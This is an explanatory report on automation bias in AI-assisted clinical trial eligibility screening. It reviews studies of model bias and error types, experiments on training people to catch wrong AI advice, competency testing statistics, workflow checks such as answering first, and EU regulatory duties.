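Software might also treat patients differently because of who they are. *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model Clinical Trial Screening* tested this with invented patients and 58 real trial protocols. The researchers wrote 15 cases for each protocol and produced 34 versions of each case. One version had no personal description, and the other 33 added labels such as race, gender, income, sexual orientation or homelessness without changing the clinical details. Nine language models scored each patient's eligibility from 1 to 5.

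Most labels shifted the models' eligibility scores by no more than 0.05 points. Only homelessness exceeded the 0.1 points that the researchers had set as the limit for a trivial difference, lowering the score by 0.12. It lowered other scores much more, by 0.60 points for whether the patient would keep to the trial's requirements and by 0.72 for whether they had the resources to take part.

Wang (2024) reported significant inequities in trial matching with language models, affecting racial, gender and other underrepresented groups. The later study's results are more reassuring, but only when the software applies a fixed clinical criterion, such as a lung function range. Many protocols also require that a patient be able to comply with the trial's procedures, and a model that reads a note mentioning homelessness may judge the patient less able to do so. A coordinator who reviews that judgement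 may find it plausible, and in a filtering workflow the coordinator would never see it.

The researchers kept the clinical details identical, so their results do not apply to patients whose records are incomplete. Homeless patients in the experiment had records as full as everyone else's, which is unlikely in practice. A site could find no bias in its software with a test like this and still lose homeless patients more often than others because their documents are missing.

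Results from live recruitment cannot yet show whether AI-assisted screening wrongly excludes some groups more than others. Mass General Brigham found no significant differences in race, gender or ethnicity between patients who enrolled after AI-assisted screening and those who enrolled after manual screening. But with 35 people in one group and 19 in the other, only a very large difference would have been significant. The comparison also covered only patients who enrolled, while unequal screening errors would appear among the eligible patients who were turned away.

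## What experiments on training have shown

To help coordinators catch more wrong determinations, a site can teach them about AI, let them practise with software that makes mistakes, or train them to verify its output. Researchers have tried all three approaches, but on physicians, students and pilots rather than screening staff. Warnings about automation bias and practice with failures each reduced only one kind of error. The evidence on general AI courses is weaker because everyone in the main trial had taken one, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

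### Physicians who had taken an AI course

Qazi and colleagues recruited physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what large language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). In the summer of 2025, 44 of these physicians each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as their usual reference sources.

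The researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases given to half of the physicians, chosen at random. The other half got the recommendations unaltered. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), physicians earned points for listing plausible diagnoses, giving findings for and against each one, choosing the most likely one and proposing next steps. Three other physicians marked the answers without knowing which group they came from.

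| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Accuracy of the leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points, which chance is very unlikely to explain.

These averages understate the harm from a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases contained no planted error. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss in the reasoning score was about 28 points per flawed case. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The others could not have been misled by it, so the loss among those who consulted it may have been nearer 40 points per flawed case. This estimate is rough, but it means that a course graduate who opened a wrong recommendation often did much worse.

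The trial does not measure the course's effect, because everyone in both groups had taken it. Untrained physicians might also have lost 14 points, or they might have lost 30. Two related trials have the same limitation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* had 60 participants, and *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested cues about accuracy on 72 AI-trained physicians.

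To measure the effect of training, researchers would need to randomly assign physicians to take the course or not, and then give half of each group the planted errors. The benefit of the course would be the untrained physicians' loss minus the trained physicians' loss. If untrained physicians lost 21 points and trained ones 14, the course would have removed a third of the harm. Detecting that seven-point benefit as reliably as Qazi and colleagues could detect a 14-point loss would take about 16 times as many people, or roughly 700. The number needed quadruples because the benefit is half the size of that loss, and quadruples again because comparing two losses is less precise than measuring one.

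### Whether the AI made the difference

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information harms reasoning whatever its source. The same physicians might have done just as badly if they had found the same wrong diagnoses in a colleague's notes, in which case the result would not be specific to automation. The experiment that Sánchez describes supports their objection, since wrong advice attributed to a human expert did similar harm.

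Another control group would show whether part of the harm came from trusting a machine. Its members would get the same wrong recommendations, in the same words, but believe they came from a human colleague. If they did better than the physicians who got the errors from ChatGPT, trust in a machine would explain part of the harm, but if they did just as badly, wrong information in general would be enough to explain it.

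Including a group that gets no advice would also help. Qazi and colleagues compared wrong advice with mostly right advice, so some of the gap could be due to the first group lacking correct advice. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) included a group with no AI explanation in a randomised trial of 111 novice medical students. Compared with no explanation, misleading AI explanations made the students less accurate, while correct ones gave no significant improvement. The harm to these novices therefore went beyond the loss of correct advice. It might be smaller for physicians, who have more knowledge to fall back on.

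The objection that people defer to any confident advice, not just a computer's, matters to a trial site mainly when it decides what a training course should contain. A coordinator who confirms an incorrect "met" without opening the record has made a commission error, even if they would have trusted a colleague just as readily. But if the objection is right, lessons on how language models work will not address the main cause. The investigator would also need the training, because the coordinator's confirmed file is itself confident advice.

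### Lectures, practice cases and literacy scores

Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, piloted a shorter form of training with 185 second-year medical students. The students heard a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked through a diagnostic case with an AI chatbot, ranking the possible diagnoses before and after using it.

Accuracy improved with AI for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for 94. The students who had done worst without AI gained most, although some of that gain would have happened anyway because they had more room to improve. As in the trials of AI-trained physicians, no untrained group is described, so the exercise shows only that a lecture did not prevent AI from making some answers worse.

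Hayden and colleagues also asked students how much the AI chatbot had influenced them. Students who improved and students who got worse both rated its influence higher than students whose accuracy did not change. The researchers take this as a sign that students could not reliably tell helpful from harmful influence. That may be true, but students were rating how much the chatbot influenced them, not whether it helped, so a student whose answer got worse because of it would be right to rate its influence highly.

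Some training studies have a control group but don't measure whether people check an AI's answers. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), 141 people learned about AI by playing the part of a language model in training, and 133 were in a control group. The role-play group scored higher on AI literacy afterwards, at 55.2 against 51.4. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, from 5.13 to 4.70 with the role-play and from 4.91 to 4.54 without it, perhaps because both groups had read about AI's limitations. The study tested whether literacy protects people from persuasion, so participants didn't have to check an AI's answer against evidence. If a trial site tested its coordinators only with a literacy questionnaire, a higher score would show that they had learned something about AI, but not that they would check its answers against patient records such as discharge letters.

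### Letting people see the software fail

Experience of failure has had a clearer effect on what people check. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, reports an experiment in which 24 engineering students operated a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid raised an alarm, identified the fault and recommended a repair. The students could check the aid by calling up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

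The researchers told all of the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. Half of the students then trained with an aid that raised no alarm for two of ten faults, while the others trained with one that worked perfectly. In the later test, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Warned and saw missed alarms in training | Warned only |
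|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm was on | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 18% | 80% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 18% | 22% |

Each group had only about a dozen people, but the difference between them at the first fault the aid missed is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The warning alone did little good, since four in five people who were only told that the aid might fail made an omission error the first time it did.

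Seeing missed alarms did not protect students from acting on the wrong diagnosis. Across the two groups, 74% carried out the wrong repair, with almost equal numbers in each. While the aid was working properly, both groups had looked at about 60% of the readings needed to verify its diagnoses. The students who saw missed alarms had learned that the alarms could fail, but they trusted the diagnoses as before.

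In an earlier study described by Bahner and colleagues, Manzey, Bahner and Hüper exposed trainees to false diagnoses instead of missed alarms. Those trainees later cross-checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only been told that failures might occur, but they did not check more while the aid was silent. Commission errors were linked to low levels of checking, so more checking should prevent some of them. However, the benefit found was in checking, and fewer wrong repairs are only an inference from it.

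The inference is limited because getting people to look at more evidence would not help those who have already seen it. About a fifth of the students who carried out the wrong repair had looked at every reading that contradicted it, much like the coordinator who has an FEV1 of 82% on the screen and still confirms "met".

Applied to screening, the two experiments suggest that coordinators need to experience each type of failure separately. A coordinator who has seen the software misread spirometry reports may check every FEV1 but still assume that a patient without a steroid warning isn't taking steroids. To learn that warnings can be missing, that coordinator would have to work through a file like Ruth Adler's, in which the software fails to flag the prednisone.

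### Instructions to verify

The psychologist Linda Skitka tested whether instructions alone can change behaviour, as part of a research programme with NASA, which was concerned about pilots who trusted their flight computers too much. In the experiments Skitka describes in *Automation*, students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events and told them which buttons to press.

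A first experiment with 80 students measured how much the aid contributed to omission errors. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed an average of 0.18. The aid still improved overall performance from 84 to about 89 correct responses out of 100.

The second experiment, with 144 students, compared three sets of instructions. Everyone learned that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave six wrong directives during the session.

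| Instructions | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid's directives | 3.84 |
| You must check every directive | 3.31 |
| You must check every directive, plus an explanation of omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Students who heard about the errors made a third fewer commission errors than those with the usual instructions. They still followed 43% of the wrong directives, even though a gauge on the same screen contradicted them. Half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every directive, but it made no detectable difference.

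Skitka reports that the explanation also worked better than the order to check on its own, but the printed figures give weaker support for this. Each set of instructions went to 32 crews of one or two students, and crews given the same instructions typically differed from their average by about two errors, so a gap of 0.72 errors could easily arise by chance. The experiment is also too small to show that ordering people to check has no effect. The safest reading is that students did better with both the order and the explanation than with neither.

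None of the instructions reduced omission errors, and participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events. That fits the life-support experiment, in which a warning was not enough but seeing missed alarms was. Omission errors might be harder to prevent with instructions because a wrong directive gives the user something specific to compare with a gauge, while a missing one gives no cue to look.

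*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, the review that explains automation bias in terms of how people allocate attention, states that the bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with Skitka's results if "prevented" means eliminated. A site would still gain from cutting commission errors by a third, provided it did not then assume its staff were immune.

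### A second person and a sense of responsibility

Skitka also compared students working alone with students working in pairs. One member of each pair flew and pressed the buttons, and the other helped monitor the instruments while solving multiplication problems to simulate a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made as many errors as the students working alone. The journal version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), reports the same result for both omission and commission errors.

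Participants followed about 54% of the wrong directives. Pairs would have followed only about 29% if each person had judged the directives independently and one objection had been enough to stop an error. Either the second person was no more likely to object once the aid had given a directive, or each relied on the other to keep watch. The experiment does not show which.

The pairs in the experiment watched one screen at the same time, whereas a coordinator passes an eligibility file on to an investigator. An investigator with half an hour free of interruptions may do better than a co-pilot who is also doing arithmetic. But a site has no reason, based on this experiment, to count a second signature as a second check unless it has evidence that the second person looks at the record.

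Responsibility might explain why some people check and others do not. In Skitka's first experiment, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors. In *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied students and commercial pilots in simulated flight tasks. In both groups, people who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors.

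These comparisons are between people who felt accountable and people who did not, and careful people may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Assigning accountability is a better test, and it had less effect. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report that imposing accountability on pilots in computerised cockpits did not significantly change their performance. The difference emerged only when they later compared pilots by how accountable they said they felt.

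*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a later, more encouraging experiment in which 52 students searched images for enemies with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable. Students may have felt the added accountability more than professional pilots, who are already responsible for their passengers' safety.

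Like the pilots, investigators already bear responsibility for each eligibility decision, so another reminder of it may change little. A reminder might have more effect on a coordinator who thinks the software does the screening and the investigator is responsible for the result.

### Which results apply to trial staff

The error rates from these experiments should not be applied to trial sites. Students operating a joystick have less attention to spare than a coordinator at a desk, and they have nothing at stake. But coordinators' checks take much longer. Skitka's students could verify a directive by glancing at a gauge. If telling them to check had an uncertain effect, the same instruction is unlikely to make a coordinator spend 15 minutes searching a patient's records for a course of steroids while other patients wait.

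The finding that people learn about one type of failure at a time is more likely to hold for eligibility screening. It does not depend on the joystick or the spacecraft, and screening software also combines functions that can fail separately, such as finding a document, reading a value and applying a rule. No experiment described here has tested the finding with screening staff.

Clinicians' knowledge of the medical question may limit what AI training can do. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians without formal AI education to judge real cases of possible autism, some with the help of software. When the software was wrong, clinicians who had finished their medical training were right 67% of the time, while trainees were never right. The percentages imply only six decisions by the first group and four by the second, too few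 for the figures to mean much. But Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes the same pattern. Experienced physicians stayed accurate when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students were more inclined to defer to it.

The physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial had taken an AI course and were still misled, so medical and AI training together do not guarantee protection against automation bias. Leroy and colleagues recommend AI-literacy training for clinicians who use their software, but they did not test any. For a coordinator new to lung disease, an hour on how steroid courses appear in local records might prevent more errors than an hour on how language models work, but nobody has compared the two.

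### How long the effects last

Bahner and colleagues tested people for 100 minutes on the same day as the training, and Skitka's participants went straight from instructions and practice to the test, so neither experiment can show whether coordinators would still be checking six months after a course.

In the life-support experiment, one failure on the job taught students as much as two in training. When the automated aid first missed a fault, students who had only received a warning overlooked it in 80% of cases. They overlooked the second missed fault in only 22%, about the same rate as the trained group. Screening coordinators may learn less from experience, because they may never find out about an omission error.

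Three experiments suggest that an aid's failure, when people notice it, affects them more than trouble-free experience does. One, in *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey), varied how long people used an aid before it failed, and whether that failure was their first or second. The other two are in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). But trouble-free experience is far more common than failure. In the life-support experiment, people did not check the aid less over the nine faults it handled correctly, though a coordinator may go much longer without noticing an error.

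### Whether training makes people reject correct output

Training that makes coordinators more suspicious could also make them override correct determinations. The experiments on training provide little evidence about this. The Skitka and Bahner studies counted what people did when the aid failed, but did not report whether training led anyone to reject its correct advice. Physicians in the Qazi study did well with mostly correct recommendations, but there was no untrained group to show whether the course had made them use good advice more or less.

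*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which did not involve training, shows how much harm undirected scepticism can do. Participants received advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, with different amounts of detail about how it had reached its answer. They overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. They relied on the AI appropriately in 62% to 67% of trials, depending on the display, while always following it would have been right in 75%. The more detailed displays helped because people followed the AI more often, not because they got better at telling right advice from wrong.

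*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of various attempts to improve reliance on AI, likewise finds mixed results. A course could easily appear to succeed because staff override more of the AI's incorrect determinations, if nobody counts the correct ones they also override.

The earlier formula for accuracy with AI shows when the trade is worthwhile. Suppose that training raises the share of wrong determinations the hypothetical reviewer corrects from 30% to 50%, and the share of right ones the reviewer overrides from 3% to 4%.

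- If the AI is right 90% of the time, the reviewer corrects an extra 20 errors in every 1,000 determinations and introduces nine new ones. Accuracy rises by 1.1 percentage points.
- If the AI is right 98% of the time, the reviewer corrects an extra four errors in every 1,000 and introduces about ten. Accuracy falls by 0.6 points.

So the same training can help with one tool and do harm with a better one. The type of error matters as well as accuracy, since a site might accept wrongly excluding several more patients to keep one patient out of a trial that could injure them.

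## What training for screening staff can contain

There appears to be no published course that teaches screening staff to catch an AI's errors and then measures whether they do, so a site that wants such a course has to assemble it from parts. The table marks a part as "extrapolated" if something similar worked for other people at other tasks, and as "proposed" if it is reasonable but untried. No part is marked "tested", because nobody has measured the effect of any of them on screening staff.

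| Part of the programme | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson on where the software errs | Proposed | Studies of the software, not of training |
| One-page list of criteria to trust less | Proposed | The site's own validation results |
| Lesson on the disease, the protocol and local records | Extrapolated | Experienced physicians usually resisted wrong suggestions better |
| Order to check, with an explanation of commission and omission errors | Extrapolated | Students given both followed fewer wrong directives |
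| Practice with missing warnings | Extrapolated | Engineering students overlooked fewer faults |
| Practice with wrong determinations | Extrapolated | Trainees cross-checked an aid's diagnoses more thoroughly |
| Judging each file unaided first, with feedback afterwards | Proposed | Researchers use the first answer to measure reliance, not to teach |
| Competency test and retraining | Proposed | The test comes from a framework that Wójcik and colleagues describe as unvalidated |

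### Where the software errs

Ghosh, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Cohort Discovery*, a survey of trial matching with language models, sort the models' errors into three groups:

- **Information isolation errors.** The model takes the wrong fact from the record or the criterion. It may miss or misread a diagnosis, a number, a unit, a period of time or a negation. Treating 14 April as the date of Ruth Adler's last dose of azithromycin is an error of this kind.
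- **Reasoning errors.** The model draws the wrong conclusion from the facts, as GPT-4o did when it placed an FEV1 of 82% in a range that ends at 80%. It may also fail to infer something an expert would see, or decide a criterion when it lacks the necessary information, such as a specialist's opinion.
- **Inconsistency errors.** The rationale and the determination do not match. The rationale may be right and the determination wrong, or the reverse.

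Coordinators need a different check for each type of error. They can catch an inconsistency by reading the output, and many reasoning errors by redoing the comparison with the trial criteria, but they usually have to go back to the record to catch a wrongly extracted fact. Ghosh and colleagues report that models recognise medical terms and measurements well but still have difficulty with negations, so a phrase such as "no longer taking prednisone" makes a good training example.

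The survey does not show how often each error occurs. PANCR-AI, a study at a French cancer centre, gives some indication of which criteria cause trouble. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, Claessens, Simon and colleagues (2026) had three language models match 85 patients to the trials open to them at the time, for a total of 341 patient-trial pairs. Two oncologists independently judged the same pairs from the same reports, and a third settled their disagreements.

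The models disagreed with the oncologists more often on longer criteria. A likely reason is that long criteria tend to contain several conditions, so errors can add up within one criterion as they do across a whole protocol.

The length of a criterion is a rough guide, though. The paper does not give the size of the effect, and some of the disagreements may be the oncologists' mistakes, since people also find long criteria hard. Content matters too, as the models did poorly on past events that were still clinically relevant and on recent conditions that had resolved, but had few problems with age, pregnancy and the location of metastases.

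GPT-4.5 wrongly excluded 29 of the 180 eligible pairs and wrongly included 13 of the 161 ineligible ones. (The paper's results table swaps these two columns of errors, as its percentages show.) Staff therefore need practice with both kinds of error.

All three models are old, and they had an easier task than a coordinator's software. They worked from summaries written for a case meeting, and the researchers removed criteria that the summaries could not settle, such as life expectancy. When information was missing or contradictory, the study counted the criterion in the patient's favour. It therefore provides little evidence about criteria that depend on scattered documents.

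### A one-page list of criteria to trust less

A site can replace these general hints with its own results. Wójcik and colleagues recommend testing the software on the site's past records, against documented correct answers, before anyone uses it in a trial. An overall accuracy figure is of little use to a coordinator reviewing a single determination, but the site can use the same results to identify which criteria need a search of the record.

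Suppose Ruth's clinic tests its software on 60 past charts. Two experienced staff members determine the correct answers without seeing the software's output. Every exclusion criterion on the list is worded as a requirement, so "wrongly met" always means the software passed a patient it should have failed.

| Requirement | Wrongly met | Wrongly not met | Instruction to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 40 or over | 0 of 2 | 0 of 58 | Check the date of birth |
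| FEV1 above 40% and below 80% of predicted | 1 of 20 | 1 of 40 | Compare the number with both limits |
| No steroid tablets in the past six weeks | 4 of 10 | 1 of 50 | Search all letters and prescriptions from the period |
| No azithromycin in the 30 days before randomisation | 2 of 5 | 0 of 55 | Search for doses after the cited date |

The software made two errors on FEV1 and two on azithromycin, so it was 97% accurate on both. But it passed only one of the 20 patients with an unsuitable FEV1, compared with two of the five who had recently taken azithromycin. Overall accuracy does not reflect this difference because so few patients had taken the drug. A site should therefore count errors separately for patients who meet a requirement and patients who do not.

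Two out of five is still very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 77%. The clinic could narrow the interval by adding charts of patients known to have taken azithromycin. Until it has more data, it can put long criteria, resolved conditions and negations on the list as a precaution. Steroids and azithromycin belong at the top also because no later test is likely to catch an error on either.

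The list could also do harm by leading staff to stop checking criteria that aren't on it. Nobody has tested whether this happens. A line at the bottom telling staff to check a few unlisted criteria for each patient would reduce the risk and might reveal a new weakness in the software.

Small sites may not have the staff to run a validation. Wójcik and colleagues suggest that the sponsor should then supply the evidence, and a site could ask for it to be broken down by criterion. But results from other hospitals may not transfer, because hospitals write in different languages and use their own abbreviations. On the French summaries in PANCR-AI, Mistral-7B found 166 of the 180 eligible pairs, more than GPT-4.5 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claessens and colleagues suggest that its training on French text may partly explain this.

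### A practice session

Each practice file contains one requirement and a few documents, so that a coordinator can finish it in about five minutes and complete 12 in an hour. The procedure is:

1. The coordinator reads the file without the software and writes down a determination and the page that supports it.
2. The software's determination, rationale and citation appear.
3. The coordinator opens the cited page in the record, then looks for later or contradictory entries.
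4. The coordinator gives a final determination and names the page that settles it.
5. The trainer reveals the right answer, the page it comes from and the kind of error, if any, that the software made.

In one file, a trial requires that patients have no current chest infection. A letter of 3 May diagnoses pneumonia, and a letter of 24 May reports that the patient has recovered. The software returns "not met" and quotes the first letter. A coordinator who has read both letters should have written "met" in the first step. If the coordinator switches to "not met" after seeing the software's answer, the trainer can tell that the software caused the mistake and ask what made its output persuasive. If only the final answer were recorded, the trainer could not tell whether the coordinator had been swayed by the software or had not read the second letter.

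Of the 12 determinations, six are correct and six are wrong, and each group is split evenly between "met" and "not met". Coordinators therefore can't tell from the word on the screen whether a determination is correct, and one who accepts or rejects all 12 scores only six. At least one of the wrong "met" determinations should involve a missing warning, like the one about Ruth's prednisone, because people who have practised only with visible mistakes may not learn to look for omissions.

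A session in which half the software's determinations are wrong could make staff too suspicious of software that is usually right, so the trainer should tell them the error rate from the site's validation. For the last few files, staff can also see the determination without first giving their own answer, because coordinators normally see it first at work.

Feedback may not be enough to change behaviour. The clinicians in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment received it after every case and still accepted half of the wrong recommendations. However, the experiment was not meant as training, and nobody has compared practice sessions with and without feedback for screening staff.

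Investigators need different training files, because they usually see a determination after a coordinator has confirmed it. Their set can include files in which the coordinator and the software agree and are both wrong. An investigator with ten minutes for a file of 35 criteria cannot recheck them all, but can use the one-page list to choose which to reopen. The exercise shows whether the investigator uses the list this way.

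The session should also cover software that the site has not approved. Wójcik and colleagues describe an invented coordinator who pastes a long document into a public chatbot and gets a plausible summary that leaves out an exclusion criterion. The site cannot later determine which model produced the summary or whether the pasted text identified the patient. Wójcik and colleagues recommend training with concrete examples like this and giving staff an approved tool for the same task.

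### What a competency test can show

A competency test uses new files and gives no feedback until the end. For example, a test with 20 seeded errors (determinations known to be wrong) and 40 correct determinations would take two hours at two minutes each.

A coordinator who catches 16 of the 20 errors scores 80%. With so few errors, the score is only a rough estimate of the share the coordinator would catch over many similar files. One standard method, the Wilson interval, gives the range of plausible values:

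(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the score (0.8), *n* is the number of seeded errors (20) and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from roughly 58% to 92%, so the coordinator may miss anywhere from about 8% to 42% of errors.

A pass mark of 16 will therefore misclassify many people:

| Share of errors the coordinator catches in the long run | Chance of scoring 16 or more |
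|---|---|
| 60% | 5% |
| 70% | 24% |
| 80% | 63% |
| 90% | 96% |

More than a third of coordinators who really catch 80% would fail, and almost a quarter of those who catch 70% would pass. To keep the whole interval above 80%, the site would have to require a perfect score, because even 19 out of 20 gives a lower limit of 76%.

A better use of the test is to sort people into three groups. For example, a coordinator who caught 18 or more errors could start work, one who caught 13 or fewer could repeat the training, and anyone in between could take a second set of files. If the coordinator caught 32 errors out of 40 over both sets, the interval would narrow to between 65% and 90%. If they caught 80 out of 100, it would be 71% to 87%. Few sites will hold a test that long, but seeded errors in live work could supply the extra data.

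The site should also report the two kinds of error separately. A coordinator who scores 16 may have caught all ten wrong "not met" determinations but only six of the ten wrong "met" ones, letting four ineligible patients through. Wójcik and colleagues' framework allows no ineligible patients to enter the screening log during a pilot. No realistic pass mark can guarantee that, so a coordinator who passes still needs someone to check their work.

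The 40 correct determinations prevent a coordinator from passing by rejecting everything. Suppose the coordinator who caught 16 of the 20 errors also overrides four of the 40 correct determinations, or 10%. If the software is right 95% of the time at work, the coordinator would, at the same rates, correct 40 errors in every 1,000 determinations and introduce 95 new ones, leaving more errors than the software made on its own. To break even, the coordinator could override no more than about 4% of the correct determinations, and a test with only 40 of them is too short to tell 4% from 10%.

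People also try harder when they know someone is scoring them, so the results probably overstate how many errors staff would catch during routine screening.

### When to retrain

The experiments on training measured its effects only on the same day, so they give no basis for choosing between retraining every six months and every year. A site has better reasons to retrain when something changes:

- **A new model version.** The new version may make fewer errors but make them on different criteria, so the old list could send staff to the wrong places. The site should repeat the validation and revise the list before it retrains anyone. Wójcik and colleagues would suspend a tool whose model has changed without revalidation. Sites need a contract that obliges the vendor to announce such changes, because staff may not notice them.
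- **A new protocol.** Staff need practice files for the new criteria and, if the disease is unfamiliar, a lesson on how it appears in local records.
- **A protocol amendment.** If the steroid limit changed from six weeks to eight, coordinators would need a few files with courses seven weeks ago, not the whole programme again. EMA's text of the ICH guideline allows a site to activate trial-specific system updates that result from an amendment only after it has all the necessary approvals. Staff who train early must therefore keep applying the old limit until then.

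A change to the prompt, the written instruction to the model, should be treated like a new model version. Sheth and Brathwaite (2025), in *Pre-Screening Reimagined*, recommend reusable prompts that every coordinator applies to every record, partly to reduce human error. This would make screening more consistent, but a fault in a shared prompt would affect every patient.

Wójcik and colleagues point out that most trial budgets have no item for validation or training, and that work without funding or a named person responsible is unlikely to happen. A site could raise this with the sponsor before accepting the software.

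### What the rules require

The ICH guideline on Good Clinical Practice already requires people who assist in a trial to be trained for any delegated tasks that go beyond their usual training and experience. Fimea (2025), the Finnish medicines regulator, gives the example of a laboratory technician who routinely takes blood and needs very little extra training. The UK guidance *Clinical trials for medicines* likewise ties training in Good Clinical Practice to each person's role. For a coordinator who has only screened by hand, checking AI determinations is probably a new task that calls for training.

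The guideline's rules on delegation records and on training the users of computerised systems also apply here. According to Bregnhoj's presentation *Data governance*, published by EMA, the sponsor is responsible for meeting the guideline's expectations for systems it puts in place. A site that receives screening software from a sponsor can therefore expect help with the training.

These rules do not set a pass mark or call for seeded errors. Wójcik and colleagues advise sites to go further by keeping a training log, checking competency and listing AI-related tasks in the delegation log. An inspector could then see who was trained to check the software and when.

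In the European Union, the AI Act adds a general duty for deployers. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, a copy of the Act's first chapter, defines deployers as people or bodies that use an AI system under their authority, except for personal purposes. A hospital that runs a trial site normally fits this definition. The Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, but Wójcik and colleagues conclude that a commercial language model used for prescreening is still covered. It is less clear whether the Act covers a tool that a hospital built only to screen for its own trials, because the wording of the exemption could be read to include it.

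The duty became weaker in July 2026. The original Article 4 required deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, deployers must instead "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", taking account of people's knowledge and experience and the setting in which they use the system. They need not guarantee any particular level of literacy in any individual. Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller organisations as one reason for the change.

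A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls this an obligation of means, which is a duty to make an effort but not to achieve a result. It gives 27 July 2026 as the date the change took effect. Sites must still act, but the article does not require a competency test. General AI training might satisfy it without making coordinators any better at finding a missed course of steroids.

Article 14 of the AI Act is more specific. It requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system can remain aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways for a system to become one:

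- The system is a product, or a safety component of a product, under certain EU product laws, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Some medical devices fall into this group. Wójcik and colleagues conclude that software for running trials is normally not a medical device, given its intended purpose.
- The system has a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes decisions on eligibility, but only for essential public benefits and services, and only when public authorities or those acting for them use the system. According to Wójcik and colleagues, this does not clearly cover the prescreening of trial participants.

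Article 14 therefore usually does not bind prescreening tools, although a product with several functions could be an exception. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* notes that the draft guidelines treat software that prioritises emergency patients as high-risk. The rules are not yet in force even for high-risk systems. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* gives the start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

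Training could bring a site under the high-risk rules if it uses AI to assess staff. Wójcik and colleagues say that Annex III covers AI that monitors or evaluates the performance of site staff, so a system that uses AI to rate coordinators based on their overrides might qualify. A spreadsheet that counts the seeded errors a coordinator caught would not, because it is not AI.

The profession's own calls for training come closer to what coordinators need than the AI Act does. Sheth and Brathwaite argue in the journal of the Association of Clinical Research Professionals that coordinators must become "AI-literate", meaning that they know when to trust an AI-generated match and when to question it. This doesn't require deep technical expertise. They recommend structured training but provide no curriculum or way to test the result, and their article is not a formal standard from the association.

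## Checks built into the screening workflow

Training works only if staff remember to check when they are busy. A site can also build checks into the screening process, for example by having the software withhold its determination until the coordinator has given an answer. Researchers have tested this kind of check on physicians and students. Source rules, audits and decision logs, which come later in the process, are supported mostly by published guidance and arithmetic, because nobody appears to have measured their effect on screening staff.

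### Answering before the AI does

Cognitive forcing means interrupting people so that they think a case through before accepting an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces it to medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. In AI-assisted work, the usual method is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

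In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an early experiment, cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance more than explanations did. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most, and participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best.

Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, tested whether it matters when people see AI advice. Trainee teachers chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios. The AI's advice was right in six and misleading in six. One group answered before seeing the advice and could then revise their answers, while another saw the advice from the start.

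| | Answered first | Saw the advice first |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers when the advice was wrong | 53.5% | 37.3% |
| Right answers when the advice was right | 65.2% | 66.2% |
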